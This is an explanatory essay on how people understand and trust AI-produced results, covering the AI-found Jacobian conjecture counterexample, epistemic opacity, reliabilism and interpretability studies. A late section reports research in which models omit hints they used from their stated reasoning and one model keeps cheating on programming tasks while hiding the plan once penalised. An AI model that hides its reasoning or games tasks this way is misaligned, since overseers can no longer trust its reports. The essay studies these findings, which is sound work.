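Tao's example is a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which Tao covered with frustrated notes when he was young. By struggling with such papers, he came to understand how Bourgain thought. One gifted reader's experience is limited evidence, and many other readers presumably gave up. Still, Tao warns of a real difficulty. A developer could train an AI system to mark the steps that took it longest, but those might not be the steps people find hard.

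Canonicalization is the slowest stage and, in Tao's view, the most valuable. It produces the definitions that let later readers treat a long argument as a single item. He also suggests that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. By that standard, even a formally verified proof is incomplete if nobody can explain it.

### How mathematicians digested the Jacobian counterexample

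Some months before the Riemann proof, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. He announced it on X on 19 July 2026 with the words "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx", which Monash Lens used as the title of an article.

The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn one point into another. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) can be undone by subtracting *y*² from the first coordinate. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches areas or volumes near each point. Wherever it is not zero, the map can be undone locally, meaning that nearby points go to different places. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map can always be undone by another polynomial map if its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere.

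Alpöge's map works in three dimensions. If *u* stands for 1 + *xy*, it sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these coordinates:

- *u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −¼), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−¼, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. For the second point, the last coordinate of the image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

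Verification was therefore quick. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the map in Isabelle on 20 July (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026), and others checked it in Lean the same day. But these checks didn't explain why the map works. The determinant of a general map of this degree has more than a thousand coefficients, and for this map all but one of them had to be zero.

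Two days after the announcement, Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new. The idea he explains is polynomial multiplication. Multiplying a linear expression in two variables *s* and *t*, such as *s* − ½*t*, by a quadratic one gives a cubic. We can't tell from the cubic alone which linear expression it came from, because a cubic with three different linear factors can be split into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways.

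However, if we know which factor was the linear one, and the quadratic doesn't contain the same factor, then a slight change in the cubic changes each factor only slightly, and we can still tell which one we started with. We can therefore undo multiplication locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires.

It remains to get the dimensions right. A linear expression has two coefficients, a quadratic has three and a cubic has four, so multiplication turns five numbers into four. Tao imposes two conditions to leave three numbers on each side. One rules out a common factor and fixes the scale, since doubling the linear factor and halving the quadratic leaves the product unchanged. The other keeps only the cubics in which *s*²*t* has coefficient 1. Tao's formulas then turn Alpöge's three points into three pairs of factors:

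| Point | Linear factor | Quadratic factor |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −¼) | *t* | *s*² − ¼*t*² |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | *s* − ½*t* | *st* + ½*t*² |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −*s* − ½*t* | −*st* + ½*t*² |

The product is *s*²*t* − ¼*t*³ in every row. The three points go to the same place because they are three ways of splitting the same cubic.

The pairs of factors that satisfy both conditions form a curved space inside five dimensions, and the method works only if polynomials can match that space exactly with ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao showed by calculation that they can, but wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this "miracle". In August, van Dobben de Bruyn proved exactly which choices of the second condition make the method work, without choosing coordinates or using AI, in *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026).

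Mathematicians soon adapted the idea. In a preprint dated 20 July, A. Gallagher described an infinite family of counterexamples. Gao's *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) gave a general method whose simplest case is Alpöge's map. *An Explicit Characteristic-2 Counterexample to the Separable Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) used the factoring of cubics to settle a related question in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

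Someone who has grasped the idea can also see where it stops working. Multiplying two linear factors, *as* + *bt* and *cs* + *dt*, fails to give a counterexample in two dimensions, where the conjecture is still open. The condition on common factors becomes *ad* − *bc* = 1. If we also keep the coefficient of *st* at 1, then *ad* + *bc* = 1, so *ad* = 1 and *bc* = 0. These equations describe two surfaces that cross rather than a single plane, and the other choices of coefficient fail too.

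In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, asked how a person could have found the map. He chose *x* + *x*²*y* + *x*³*z* as one of the three polynomials because a polynomial that factorises like this one can't be a coordinate of an invertible map. He then made the simplest choice he could at each step and arrived at Alpöge's map, apart from changes of scale. The algebra needs only university mathematics, but he took the starting point from Alpöge's example, so his route looks easier than it would have been in June. His paper also explains how to reach the map more than why the map works.

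*Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, uses some simple properties to explain which combinations of *x*, *y* and *z* appear in the map, but leaves the coefficients as an open problem. In Tao's account, the coefficients come from the multiplication.

By November, *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) could describe the counterexample in a sentence. Each point of the space stands for a cubic with one of its factors marked, and the map removes the mark.

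### Results that have been harder to digest

The Jacobian counterexample was in some ways easy to grasp. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has pointed out that a counterexample is a single object, while a proof has to cover every case, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. This counterexample also fits in three lines and turned out to depend on factoring, which every mathematician knows well.

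Tao had more trouble with another counterexample from the same summer. The Heil–Ramanathan–Topiwala conjecture concerns copies of a function shifted in time and in frequency. Such copies can sometimes cancel, as when a sine wave is added to a copy of itself shifted by half a cycle. According to the conjecture, no finite combination of them can cancel if the original function dies away at a distance. A counterexample had appeared by early August 2026, and Tao (2026) titled his account of it *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*. The word "partial" is only weak evidence that the counterexample is hard to understand, since his account of the Jacobian map also left something unexplained, which others soon explained.

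The four colour theorem is a much clearer case. After fifty years, every version of the proof still relies on a computer to check a list of hundreds of configurations, and nobody has found an idea that makes the list unnecessary. People can follow the plan of the proof, which puts it inside Michie's human window. The list is outside the window, although nobody has shown that it must stay there.

### Can machines do the explaining?

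AI already helps explain mathematical results. Van Dobben de Bruyn notes that Andy Jiang used AI to find a geometric explanation of the map and posted it the day after Alpöge's announcement. When OpenAI released ten results from its model Astra in 2026, it said that people had used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Rubinstein also used three AI systems to write his guide to the Riemann proof.

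Weinreich objects that this turns people into messengers. He compares it to a trick in which a novice plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure of a win and a loss, or two draws, but understands nothing. He cites Tao's account of the Jacobian map as an example and describes it as a report of AI-generated thoughts. Tao himself described a smaller role for AI, writing that he had used a chatbot to discuss aspects of the problem and confirm several calculations.

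People can understand an explanation they did not find themselves. Most mathematicians learned the colour argument about dominoes from someone else, and they understand it. The trouble with Weinreich's novice is that he would be lost as soon as one of the grandmasters left the room. Weinreich's point about practice is stronger, because people who never write out an argument themselves may find it harder to learn to manage alone.

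Readers' impressions are a poor guide to whether an explanation has worked, and a test on another machine is not enough either. In 2025 John Hewitt, Been Kim (one of Schut's co-authors) and colleagues taught language models invented words for concepts such as giving short answers, then asked the models to define them. They checked a definition by substituting it for the invented word in a prompt and seeing whether the model behaved the same way. Some definitions passed even though they looked unrelated to the concept to people, and the researchers called these "machine-only synonyms". Likewise, a concept that passed AlphaZero's teaching filter could be one that another network can learn but a grandmaster can't.

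A better test would give people new questions to answer without the machine. Researchers could divide mathematicians at random into two groups, one with the machine's explanation and the other with only the checked proof. Both groups would study for the same time and then try to predict what happens when a condition changes. For the Jacobian map, they might have to say what goes wrong with two linear factors. If the group with the explanation did clearly better, they would have learned something from it.

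Such a trial would take a few days for a result as short as the Jacobian map. It might take years for the Riemann proof, and few people know enough number theory to take part. Tao's expert-level talk is an easier substitute, provided the audience can interrupt, because a speaker can memorise a machine's text but not the answers to unforeseen questions.

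## When is it reasonable to rely on predictions nobody can explain?

Formal and interactive proofs let people check an answer as soon as they receive it. A mathematician, for example, can have a machine check the proof of a theorem she can't explain. A computer can also list every multiplication behind a forecast of rain next Tuesday, but even if all of them are correct, it may not rain. People usually have to act on a prediction before they know if it is true, so their trust must rest on something other than a check of its steps.

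Some predictions can be checked much sooner than others. A weather forecaster knows by Tuesday night whether Tuesday's forecast was right. A biologist may need months of laboratory work to learn whether a predicted molecule has the right shape. A doctor who admits a patient because a program predicts complications may never learn what would have happened if the patient had stayed home.

### Proteins and the weather

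A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. In a 2020 competition whose organisers kept the measured structures secret, AlphaFold's typical error in placing the chain's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom.

Later systems also predict how proteins attach to other molecules, which is harder. In 2025, Sheng Xu and colleagues compared several of these systems on 1,522 structures. AlphaFold 3 did best on most tasks, but the systems failed on more than half of the antibody-target cases. They also placed small molecules less accurately when the molecules were unlike those in their training data.

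A correct prediction of a protein's shape doesn't explain how the chain folds, why it settles into that shape, or what the network has learned. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill took a protein that holds the molecule ATP in a pocket and replaced all the amino acids lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid. This removes most of the contacts that hold ATP in place, but AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems still predicted that ATP would sit in the pocket. A chemist who understood why ATP binds there would have expected the change to matter. The systems had apparently learned where ATP usually goes in proteins of this kind, which is enough to score well on natural proteins but not to predict the effect of a drastic change.

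Weather forecasting is a closer comparison, because forecasters also have a method they understand. A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and applies the laws of motion and heat to each. A machine-learned model learns patterns from decades of past weather instead of having those laws written into it. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead. Repeating this step 40 times gives a ten-day forecast.

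The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running such a model, AIFS, as a regular service in February 2025. The Centre reported that AIFS outperformed physics-based models by up to 20 per cent on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. In June 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its cyclone model's five-day forecasts of storm positions were, on average, 140 kilometres more accurate than those of the Centre's main physics-based system.

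These models forecast where a storm will go without giving a reason, so researchers have had to test whether the forecasts are consistent with physics. In 2024, Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam reported that when they added artificial heating over the tropics in Pangu-Weather, a model from the Chinese company Huawei, the simulated atmosphere responded realistically. A 2025 experiment by Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues was less reassuring. They removed every tropical cyclone of category 3 or above from the past weather data used to train a model called FourCastNet. It forecast ordinary weather about as well as a version trained on all the data, but it could not forecast category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, so it could apply what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere but could not work out from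 weak storms how strong ones would behave.

### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced "epistemically opaque", the usual term for a computation that people cannot follow. As Durán and Formanek (2018) recount in *Grounds for trust*, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know every element of it that bears on whether to believe the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of being they are. Opacity is therefore relative to the person. A program that prints "hello world" is opaque to most people but not to an engineer who knows how the processor works.

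Durán and Formanek distinguish two ways a person can fail to know the steps of a computation. The person may have no access to the steps, perhaps because the computer discards them as it goes, or may have a complete record that is too long to check. Humphreys thought speed was the root of the problem, since a person could in principle examine each step if the computation ran slowly enough.

That seems right for a conventional weather simulation. If someone slowed it down, each step would describe something physical, such as air flowing from one box to the next. By contrast, machine-learned models contain no explicit representations of physical quantities, according to *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*. The neural network AIFS takes in temperatures and winds and produces temperatures and winds, but the numbers in between have no such labels. Duede (2022), in *Deep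 Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, observes that a network is in one sense fully transparent, because anyone can inspect all its weights. But nobody can say what the weights mean, and slowing the network down wouldn't change that. The same is true of the network Schwartz described for recognising top quarks.

### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Formanek think that people are justified in believing a computer's result if a reliable computation produced it, even if they can't inspect that computation. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory of knowledge by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. One good cup might be luck, but a reliable machine will probably make the next cup good too.

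Someone still has to show that the computation is reliable, and Durán and Formanek name four kinds of evidence:

- **Verification and validation.** Programmers confirm that the program solves its equations correctly, and scientists compare the results with measurements.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build models on different assumptions and see whether they agree. Two very different simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy, for example, can support each other.
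- **A history of use.** Earlier successes and failures count, including those of the methods used to build the program.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the model and its results make sense. Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence by itself, because an expert may have idiosyncratic views.

The evidence must be reliable too. A simulation that needs random numbers can't be trusted if its random number generator is faulty, so someone has to vouch for the generator, and then for its tests. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends. People who rely on Lean's kernel face a similar regress, but they can stop at a small program and a few axioms, while a forecaster has to stop at a judgement that the evidence is good enough.

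Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and argues that a high score does not by itself justify believing a prediction. His example is a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 on about 1,850 photographs of faces to tell criminals from other people. Its area under the curve, a standard measure, was 0.954, meaning that it would rank a random criminal's photograph above a random non-criminal's about 95 per cent of the time. When the scientists retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán says that they still had no justification for believing that any particular person was a criminal. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West have suggested a simpler explanation for the score, which is that the non-criminals were smiling more often.

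Durán's verdict is surely correct, but it shows how much his theory depends on background knowledge. People reject the network because they know something about faces and crime. On a subject they knew little about, they would have much less reason to doubt a high score.

### Rare errors, disagreements and updates

Humphreys raised a different objection, which Durán (2025) answers in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. Suppose a face-recognition program used by the police has an excellent record and then places an innocent person at the scene of a murder. The mistake hardly changes the program's success rate, but Humphreys thought a single error could be bad enough that we should no longer judge the program reliable.

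Durán replies that such errors occur when an indicator of reliability is missing, wrong or inadequate. The first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996 because a number for horizontal velocity was too large for the space reserved for it in the guidance software. The same software had worked on Ariane 4, which followed a different trajectory. Formal verification would have caught the mistake, so in Durán's view the engineers had relied on the software's track record when they also needed another kind of evidence.

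This account fits the rocket well, because its software had a specification that somebody could check. It fits a neural network less well, because nobody has a specification of "looks like the suspect" to check the program against. After a disaster, people can nearly always name a test that would have revealed the fault, but they needed to know beforehand that their list of tests was complete.

Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, explain what ordinary testing can guarantee. If researchers test a finished model on 10,000 cases drawn at random, its measured accuracy will fall within one percentage point of its true accuracy at least 95 per cent of the time. This is a theorem of statistics, and it holds for opaque models as well as simple ones. But it assumes that nobody used the test cases to choose the model, and that future cases come from the same source. When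 COVID-19 mutated, many early symptoms became less useful for predicting who had it. Models have also learned to diagnose diseases from notes in the margins of medical images, and other hospitals may not write such notes.

Grote and colleagues also suspect that computational reliabilism presupposes what it should provide. It relies on experts and established standards to assess a model, but nobody has settled how much weight a judge should give to a program's estimate of risk. In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) argues that a system's internal features are indispensable to its reliability. This matters most when conditions change. A record of a model's results can show that it has worked, but people need to know something about how it works to judge whether it will keep working.

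When a doctor disagrees with a program, computational reliabilism gives clear advice if the program is demonstrably better or worse than doctors. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that such cases are rare and hard to establish. In other cases, the doctor can't tell whether the program has made a mistake or detected something the doctor missed, and the program can't answer questions as a colleague could.

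Updates make it harder to rely on predictions nobody can explain. Suppose the old version of a program gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the new version gets 930 right, including 850 of the original 900. The new version is better overall, but it fails on 50 cases where users had learned to trust the program. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* uses the term "update opacity" for the inability to say why the new version answers differently. It considers asking developers to preserve as many of the old correct answers as possible, which would reduce surprises but not explain those that remain. In this example, the update preserves 850 of 900, or 94 per cent.

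*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) offers a more modest version of computational reliabilism. On this view, a program's reliability gives people *defeasible* reasons to use its output, which further evidence can override. The paper also counts the joint performance of people and program as evidence, which is sensible if people make the final decision. Experiments must then determine whether the two do better together.

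### Why asthma seemed to protect people from pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers in the United States compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, to help doctors decide who needed a hospital bed and who could safely recover at home. The best neural network scored 0.86 for the area under the curve, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But Rich Caruana, who trained the network, advised against using it on patients.

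He did so because of a different model, which learned readable rules from the same data. One rule was that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. It arose because hospitals often sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

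A test of accuracy could not reveal the danger, as some invented figures show. Suppose 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20 per cent would die at home, while 11 per cent of other patients die. A model trained on hospital records predicts a 5 per cent risk for asthmatic patients. Testing it on new patients from the same hospitals confirms that figure, because those hospitals also give asthmatic patients intensive care. If doctors then use the model to decide who can go home, they send the asthmatic patients home first, and their death rate rises to 20 per cent.

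The model correctly predicted how likely a patient was to die, given the care that such patients usually receive. The doctors needed to know what would happen if that care changed, and they could predict this because they understood asthma. The model's accuracy score didn't measure this, because it came entirely from patients whose care had not changed.

The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern, but nobody could find it by reading the weights. The researchers might have corrected the network for asthma, but Caruana worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. In 2015 he and his colleagues reanalyzed the data from 14,199 patients using a method that draws a separate graph of risk for each factor and for some pairs of factors. It was about as accurate as the opaque methods they compared it with. Its graphs showed the same asthma pattern, and also a lower risk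 for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. A doctor could see each graph and correct it.

Spotting the fault took medical knowledge as well as readable rules, because a reader who knew no medicine might have accepted the rule about asthma as a surprising discovery. A randomised trial comparing patients treated on the model's advice with others could also have exposed the fault, though some patients might have died as a result. Grote and colleagues recommend such trials for medical models but note that they are harder to run than drug trials.

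### Is opacity the real obstacle?

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that people blame opacity for limits on understanding that usually come from "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing in the world it is supposed to be about.

She begins with a model that is easy to understand. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a chequered board and moved any coin if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board soon separated into clusters. This shows how a city *could* become segregated even if its residents have only mild preferences. It doesn't show why any actual city is segregated, because discriminatory laws might be the cause. To find out, we would need evidence about why people move, which studying the coins further would not provide.

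Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

| What the network predicts | Evidence linking it to the world |
|---|---|
| Whether a mole is cancerous, from a photograph | Strong, since doctors know that appearance is a guide to melanoma |
| Which diseases a patient will develop, from medical records | Mixed, since the records partly reflect doctors' decisions about whom to test |
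| Whether a person is gay, from photographs on dating sites | Very weak, since the network also picks up grooming and styles of photograph |

When given five photographs of each of two men, the third network correctly identified the gay man 91 per cent of the time. Its makers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But a network that responds to hairstyles would achieve a similar score, so the score is very weak evidence for the theory. All three networks are opaque, so Sullivan concludes that opacity can't explain why we learn so much more from the first than from the third.

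The pneumonia model fits her account well, because it was readable and people still needed evidence about what its rule was tracking. Her claim about melanoma is less convincing. A doctor can explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy, but most of that explanation comes from what dermatologists already knew. If the network has found a new visual pattern, the doctor can't describe it or say what would change if the mole looked slightly different. So good evidence for the link seems necessary for understanding but not sufficient.

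Jensen (2025) makes a related criticism in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*. Machine-learned models come from data, so they have a link to the world that Schelling's coins lacked. Jensen thinks people usually don't know the causal mechanism behind the patterns a model finds. This describes weather models better than Sullivan's term does, since thousands of successful forecasts link them to the atmosphere, but their users still can't say why the next storm will turn north. Rakover (2022), in *How Can Behavior Be Understood if Its Explanation is Not Comprehended?*, takes the opposite view from Sullivan, that nobody can understand human behaviour through a model they don't understand. That is true if the model is supposed to be the explanation, but scientists can also use a model to find an explanation.

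### Using a model to discover something

Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which people come up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, as long as the evidence for it comes from somewhere else. Duede argues that a neural network's opacity does no harm when the network only suggests what to investigate.

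His best example comes from the mathematics of knots. In 2021 mathematicians working with DeepMind suspected a connection between the geometry of a knot and a number called its signature, which comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, when chance would have given 25 per cent, so some connection probably existed. They then measured how much each input affected the predictions and found that three inputs accounted for nearly all of the effect. The mathematicians used these three to guess a formula, found knots that contradicted it, corrected it and proved the result. The proof doesn't mention the network, so readers don't need to trust the network to accept it.

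Duede's other example concerns aftershocks. A network predicted where they would follow large earthquakes, scoring 0.85 for area under the curve, against 0.583 for the existing theory. The researchers compared its forecasts with known physical quantities and identified three measures of stress that accounted for nearly all of what it predicted. Duede calls the network's effect on the theory profound. In 2019, however, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed that a formula with two adjustable numbers predicts the aftershocks about as well as the network, which had more than 13,000. The pattern the network had picked up was simple enough for people to find without it. This hardly counts against Duede, whose argument requires only that the idea can be justified without the network.

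The distinction justifies only some uses of opaque predictions. Duede names protein folding as a case in which scientists treat the output as a finding that needs justification. A forecast on which a city bases an evacuation needs justification too. A biologist can sometimes choose whether to use an AlphaFold prediction as an idea to test or as a finding. If a predicted shape suggests that a drug might fit a protein, and the biologist then tests the drug in the laboratory, the prediction has served its purpose even if it was slightly wrong. A biologist who publishes the shape as a fact needs much better evidence.

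### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Many researchers hope to solve the problem by making models more transparent or adding explanations. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether transparency helps. Across four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online used a simple statistical model to help them estimate the prices of New York apartments.

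The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250. One group had no model. The other four saw identical predictions, but the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants saw either how much each fact added to the price or only the result. After ten practice apartments, participants estimated the prices of twelve new ones. The last two were odd, including an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction for that apartment was far too high.

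People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were best at guessing what it would predict, which suggests that they understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the results of the eight-fact model. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the workings stayed closer to the bad prediction than those who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower apartment prices gave much the same results.

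The later experiments suggest that all the numbers on the screen had distracted people from noticing that three bathrooms are a lot for one bedroom. In the third experiment, 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those shown its workings corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of transparency essentially disappeared.

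These participants were not property experts, and a formula with a few terms is far simpler than a neural network, so the results don't show that a doctor would miss the rule about asthma. They are still good evidence that people can understand how a model works without getting better at catching its errors. On ordinary apartments, people with the model did better than people without it but worse than the model alone.

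Explanations of neural networks can also mislead, because they usually come from a second program that only approximates the network. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* points out that some of these programs produce reassuring explanations even for an untrained network.

People are also poor judges of how much an explanation has taught them. In the first of a series of experiments reported in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked 16 graduate students to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood things such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The students then wrote out step by step how some of them worked, and answered a harder question about each, such as how to pick the lock. As they did so, they lowered their ratings of what they had known at the start. The effect appeared again with other groups of students, but it was smaller for knowledge of capital cities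 and absent for procedures such as baking biscuits. Rozenblit and Keil called it the "illusion of explanatory depth". People seem to mistake being able to see or use the parts of a device for knowing how they work together.

Other people's knowledge can produce a similar illusion. In 2016 Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb described invented natural phenomena to volunteers. The volunteers rated their own understanding higher if they read that scientists had explained the phenomenon, even though they learned nothing about the explanation.

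Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett argued in 2024 that AI could spread such illusions through science. Researchers who use a model to predict something may think they understand it better than they do. They may also believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit the model, or treat the model as objective when it reflects its data and its makers. Messeri and Crockett based their argument on earlier psychology and on what scientists had written about their hopes for AI. They did not measure how often scientists fall for these illusions, so their article is better read as a warning than as a finding. Rozenblit and Keil's method suggests a simple precaution. Researchers could write down how something works before they announce that a model has helped them understand it.

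### Training models to write solutions people can check

When a system can give reasons in words, developers can train it to give reasons that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a language model only to reach correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

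The researchers then trained two models against each other, a prover and a checker, using an idea from interactive proofs. The checker was much smaller, in one case with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. In each round, the checker first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover was then rewarded for solutions that the checker rated as correct, which had to be correct when it played a "helpful" role and incorrect when it played a "sneaky" one. The next round's checker trained on both kinds of solution.

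After several rounds, more of the helpful solutions were correct, and people could judge them about as well as solutions from before the training. But fewer were correct than when the model had trained for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The method also needed problems with known answers, which people lack when they most need help with checking.

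Later work has applied the idea to harder problems. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model trained with a checker that graded whole written proofs instead of final answers. Another model checked whether the faults the checker reported were real. With a great deal of computing time, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam mathematics competition for university students. DeepSeek measured whether the proofs were right but did not test whether they were easier for people to follow.

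A readable solution may also not show how the model found its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. The same year Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing down the plan.

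The reasons a model gives for an answer may not be what produced it. This matters little in mathematics, where a reader can check the written argument regardless of its source, but far more for a prediction. If a model's explanation is that a patient is at low risk because of her age and normal blood pressure, but its answer really depended on her asthma, a doctor who checks the stated reasons will find nothing wrong with them.

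The Lean proofs of 2026 show another limit. A kernel can check an unreadable proof as well as a readable one, so training against a kernel doesn't reward a model for writing clearly. Kirchner and colleagues' small checker helped readers because it failed at some of the same points where they got lost.

### When reliance is defensible

The first thing to check is the system's track record, which has to be long enough to reveal the errors that matter. If a system makes no serious mistake in *n* independent trials, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of serious mistakes is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is under one in 10,000, a developer therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a serious mistake. Weather services can test a model against decades of daily observations from all over the world. They have far fewer category 5 hurricanes to test it on, so even a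 model with an excellent overall record may have barely been tested on the storms that people fear most.

The record also counts only while conditions stay much the same. The atmosphere changes slowly enough for forecasters to notice when a model is becoming less accurate. A new version of a program has a shorter record, even if it keeps the same name. Doctors would have changed the conditions behind the pneumonia model's accuracy as soon as they used it to decide who could go home. Anyone who plans to act on a prediction should therefore ask whether doing so will change the conditions that made it accurate.

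Independent tests can make up for some gaps in the record. They should use cases the developers have never seen, including some that ought to change the answer. One such test replaced the lining of a protein's pocket, and another removed the strong storms from FourCastNet's training data. Neither required anyone to understand the network, but somebody had to understand proteins or storms well enough to recognize a good answer.

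How much evidence is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* gives the example of a doctor whose patient has either a 0.1 per cent or a 30 per cent chance of a disease. A program would label the patient "probably healthy" in both cases, but the doctor should treat them differently. If a further scan costs £200 and missing the disease does harm worth £100,000, the scan is worthwhile whenever the chance of disease exceeds 0.2 per cent. The doctor can rely on this calculation only if the program's percentages are accurate. If 1 per cent of the patients it rates at 0.1 per cent actually have the disease, the doctor should scan all of them, even though the label "probably healthy" is right for 99 per cent.

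Errors also do less harm when people can discover and undo them. A chemist who trusts a wrong protein structure may lose a few months in the laboratory, which is a reasonable risk to take with a method that is usually right. But a court can't give back the years that someone spent in prison because of a mistaken match. For decisions like that, high average accuracy is not enough, and the police should at most use a prediction that nobody can explain to decide where to look for other evidence.

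Unlike most users of opaque models, weather forecasters can compare the predictions with those of a model based on physics, which the European Centre still runs alongside AIFS. Both models start from the same estimate of the current weather, so they are not fully independent, but they calculate the forecast by different methods. When they disagree about where a hurricane will come ashore, emergency planners can prepare both stretches of coast and accept that some of the work will be unnecessary.
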